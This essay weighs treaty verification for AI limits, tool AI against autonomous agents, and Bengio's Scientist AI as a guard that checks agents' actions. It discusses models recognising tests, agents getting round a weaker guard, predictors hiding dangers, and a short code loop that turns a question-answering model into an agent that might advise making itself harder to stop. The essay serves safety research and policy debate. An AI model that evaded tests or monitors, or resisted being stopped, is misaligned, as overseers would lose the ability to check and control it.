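The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Members hold regular reviews and exchange voluntary declarations. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Members later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

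AI chips have more in common with the chemical case. They come from a few large factories, and their supply chain is narrower than that of most chemicals, so they should be easier to track. Inspectors can count them, seal them and watch workers destroy them. Companies would worry about exposing their secrets, but chemical companies had similar worries and accepted inspections.

Models and methods are more like germs. Someone can smuggle out a small sample of a germ and grow more, just as someone can copy a finished model onto a drive. Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. The same laboratory can develop a vaccine or a weapon, and similar AI research can lead to a medical tool or a more dangerous agent. An AI treaty could therefore use much of the chemical system to verify limits on hardware, but it would have to depend heavily on people like Pasechnik to reveal forbidden research.

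The chemical treaty's rule for challenge inspections would be worth copying more closely. Under that rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, so no country can block one alone. The draft AI agreement lets either the United States or China do so. Removing that power would make the agreement much easier to trust, though perhaps harder for either country to sign.

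An AI limit would also be harder to enforce than the chemical treaty. Powerful armies gave up little by joining that treaty because they had other weapons they preferred. A country that secretly broke an AI limit might hope for an enormous advantage, and one successful violation could be enough to cause the disaster the limit was meant to prevent.

### Are conduct rules easier to check?

Some conduct rules are easy to verify. A regulator can ask to see a stop button work, read a company's incident reports and check that the people who oversee a system have the authority to overrule it. Someone harmed by a violation may also complain, as the supplier whose orders were deleted would.

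It is much harder to check that a system never deceives its users or tries to escape. Inspectors would have to monitor millions of its conversations or rely on tests. Scher warns that tests can't provide definitive evidence, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Once anyone can download a model, a rule about its behaviour has to cover every copy, including those on private computers. A rule that a person must approve each military strike is hardly easier to verify than a limit on chips, because soldiers could change the software after the inspectors left.

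How reliable the checks must be depends mainly on what happens when they fail. A government that catches half the companies breaking a rule about hiring software can still deter most others with large fines. Catching half isn't enough if a single violation could permanently remove people's control over AI. If there were five secret projects and inspectors had a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing at least one would be about 41%. A conduct rule meant to prevent the same disaster would need checks at least as good, and the rule would have to work on systems that already existed.

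## Could controllable tools replace the forbidden agents?

A ban on some kinds of agent would sacrifice little if other AI systems could do most of the same work, and supporters of a limit usually think they could. They call the permitted systems *tool AI*, meaning AI that does bounded work at a person's direction and does not pursue goals independently. Critics expect tools to do the work less well, and expect people to turn them into agents anyway.

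### What counts as a tool

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a case for tool AI in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can ask for another. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that disagrees with Karnofsky, quotes his explanation that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so even an extremely capable AI could run as a tool and would have no reason to trick anyone.

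That depends on how the tool decides what to show. If it also chose the wording that made drivers most likely to accept its route, it might leave out the toll. A contributor to the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* suggested that a tool tends to separate finding the answer from deciding how to present it.

Aguirre uses "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, a tool may be high in any two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not in all three. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as a tool because it can only play Go. So does an "oracle" that answers any question brilliantly but never acts. Karnofsky would call a system that ran a warehouse by itself an agent, but it could still be a tool under Aguirre's definition.

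Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw, as opposed to a pet tiger. He doesn't claim that they are safe, and he says that systems with two of the three properties need a lot of managing. If a tool acts by itself, he wants its makers to state the probability that it will fail and justify that figure. The best justification would be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the tool down. When he wrote in 2025, programmers could prove such things only for fairly short programs, but he expected AI to help with longer ones.

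### An AI that only estimates probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a tool that could in principle become more intelligent than people. Bengio and Cohen also helped write the proposal to forbid long-term planning agents, so Scientist AI is their own idea of what developers could build instead.

They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very little ability to act and no goals. It would work as follows:

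1. It separates claims from facts. If a website says that a herb cures headaches, the system records only that the website said so. Whether the herb works is a separate question. This should keep the system from imitating the people who wrote its data, including their lies and ambitions.
2. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to short ones. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with about a thousandth of the weight.
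3. An "inference machine", which is a neural network, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It approximates an average over all the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

4. It then forgets the question. It has no memory in which to keep a plan, and its developers never reward it for what happens after it answers.

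A forecast can still affect events. If the system publicly predicted that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. Users could avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

### Using it to guard an agent

Scientist AI could also check actions proposed by AI agents. Suppose a hospital's agent proposes deleting some old files. Scientist AI gives a 90% weight to the theory that the files are duplicates, in which case the chance of harming a patient is 0.1%. It gives a 10% weight to the theory that they are the only copies, in which case the chance is 30%. The weighted average is about 3% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3), so Scientist AI would block the deletion if the limit were 1%. A system that used only the likelier theory would allow it.

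The guard has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it. It also has to account for small risks that accumulate over many actions. Suppose the odds of a disaster start at one in a million and each approved action multiplies them by 1.01. After 1,000 actions the odds are about 1 in 48, although no single action looked dangerous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest capping the total risk the agent may take, but leave the details to later work.

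The 2026 paper is mainly about whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that hides dangers from its users. It proves that, under certain assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that do about equally well on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

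Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 10,000 separate messages. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the errors might not be independent, because a single flaw in how the predictor models distressed people might make it misjudge all 10,000 messages. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, deliberate misuse, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

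By late 2026, Scientist AI was still mostly a theory. The 2026 paper describes what the first step, separating claims from facts, must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. In July, LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and test the system's core components at scale. LawZero has apparently not released a complete system. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as guards, which would be quicker but would keep some of the habits those models learned from people.

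### Why tools turn into agents

Branwen's first objection is commercial. People would rather arrive without driving than get excellent directions from Google Maps. Keeping a person involved also limits how much a faster machine can help. If a trader's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, human players once improved the results by choosing among the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

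His second objection is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a compound breaks down somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a chemist wants to find the temperature to the nearest degree. Each experiment shows only whether the compound survives at one temperature. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs about 10 experiments, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If she picks temperatures at random, she will probably need more than a thousand. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

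Recent progress supports Branwen on this point. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* says developers reward models for sequences of actions that solve a problem. During 2024, the best score on one set of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7%. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

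But Branwen counts a program as an agent even if it only chooses which picture to study next. The chemist's method requires choices but no long-term goal, and Scientist AI could suggest the most informative experiment to her. Aguirre even gives AlphaGo as an example of a tool. The learning argument is therefore strong against Karnofsky's version of tool AI but much weaker against a limit that forbids only long-term planning agents. The commercial argument applies to both, because a shop that wants its complaints settled won't be satisfied with a list of suggestions, and a company that wants to grow for twenty years would pay a lot for an agent that could plan that far ahead.

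Even a tool might recommend becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that if someone asks a tool how best to use their resources, the tool is one of those resources. It might honestly answer that they should put it in charge.

### A few lines of code

Suppose a model only answers questions. A programmer could turn it into an agent like this:

```
record = "Goal: make this shop the largest in Europe by 2036."
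repeat:
    action = ask_model(record + "What should the shop do next?")
    result = carry_out(action)
    record = record + action + result
```

The model still only answers questions and retains nothing between them. The record supplies the memory and the goal, and the fourth line supplies the ability to act. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. Real research agents use similar loops. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, describes one called Albert, in which an "explorer" makes observations, a "theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a "director" chooses what to test next.

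A limit that applied only to models would allow this one, even if the whole system was the kind of agent the limit was meant to prevent. The law would have to cover the deployed system, including its loop, its memory and whatever it could control. That would make the limit more like a conduct rule, because it would depend on what customers did with a permitted model. A company that runs the model on its own computers could watch for such loops and refuse to answer. It couldn't do that once people had downloaded the model, so lawmakers might also have to restrict who could download the most capable tools.

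The loop's advantage over an agent with a goal hidden in its training is that people can read the goal and can stop the agent by stopping the loop. But a capable enough model's honest answer to "What should the shop do next?" might be to make the loop harder to stop, even if the model had no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that agentic extensions of the predictor are part of the group's current research, so even the group developing the leading alternative to agents sees a need for some agents.

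### What people would give up

What customers would lose depends on which agents the law forbids. Companies already sell coding agents that work for hours at a time. A ban on agents that write and run their own code could force companies to withdraw these products, while the limit that Cohen and colleagues propose would probably still allow most of them. Lawmakers could also allow existing agents and forbid more capable ones, so that customers would keep the agents they rely on but miss future improvements.

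Two results from February 2026 show how much research may be possible without long-term agents. In the first, physicists chose a problem about amplitudes, which they use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a particular way, and an AI model found a simple formula hidden in their complicated expressions. According to Anthropic's February 2026 roundup, the paper would have been interesting without the formula, but the formula made further calculations possible. Finding it took strong reasoning about a question that people had set, so a tool could have done it.

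The second result is harder to classify. Towards AI's *TAI #192*, a newsletter, reported that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had produced a publishable paper in arithmetic geometry with no human intervention. Aletheia writes a proof, checks it and revises it in a loop, so it did act autonomously. But proving a theorem doesn't require money, influence or a goal that lasts beyond the proof. A mathematician could have approved each draft, which would only have slowed the work. The limit that Cohen and colleagues propose would allow such a system, although a cap on how many steps an agent may take without approval might not.

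Mathematics suits tools well because it requires no action in the outside world. Hemmadi (2026) describes a harder case, a research agent called Primus that the Toronto start-up Transformer Lab launched in August. Primus starts from a single question, reads earlier work, forms a theory, tests it in digital experiments and writes a paper. The company is using it first for machine learning research, so that the results can improve Primus. Requiring a person to approve every experiment would slow this work a great deal. But many supporters of a limit most want to prevent AI that improves itself, so the benefit is hard to separate from the danger.

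Stanford HAI (2026) reported that the best models outscored human chemists on average on a test of chemistry questions, but scored below 20% at reproducing whole astrophysics papers. That suggested AI was more useful for answering scientists' questions than for replacing them. Agents have improved quickly since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total loss, but it would probably be largest in work that a computer can do from start to finish. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours to write a program alone, 16 hours with a tool whose work she approves, and 4 hours with an agent. The tool saves her 24 hours and the agent saves her 36, so the tool provides two-thirds of the agent's savings. Suppose also that a drug takes four years to discover and six years to test in patients, and that a tool would cut discovery to one year and an agent would cut it to six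 months. Neither would shorten the trials, so patients would get the drug after 7 years with the tool or 6.5 years with the agent. The tool would provide six-sevenths of the agent's savings. A slow step limits how much time can be saved by speeding up the others, which makes human approval so costly in trading and makes agents less valuable wherever something else is slow.

### A limit that lasts until someone shows control is possible

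Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by keeping to tools, though he accepts that some cures would take longer. He adds that people can build more powerful systems later, once someone can guarantee they are safe, and that "almost everyone" would still benefit.

People who died while the limit was in force would never benefit from the agents it delayed. Suppose that advanced agents would save a million more lives a year than tools, and that the limit lasted ten years. Ten million people would die whom agents could have saved. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the limit would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Tegmark's estimate of the danger is far above that threshold, and Ball's, perhaps 0.01%, is below it. The limit would be easier to justify if we also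 counted future generations and ways of losing control that don't kill everyone. A longer limit would be harder to justify, and nobody can promise that this one would end after ten years.

Tools might shorten the wait by helping researchers work out how to build more capable systems safely, as Bengio and colleagues hope Scientist AI would. But a limit could also hinder that research, as Ball objected. Allowing a few supervised experiments on stronger agents could avoid this, at some risk of the accident the limit was meant to prevent.

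If a limit began now, Scientist AI would not be ready, so people would have to rely on existing models and narrower tools for some time. Bengio seems willing to accept that. In November 2026 he told CBS News that he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems.
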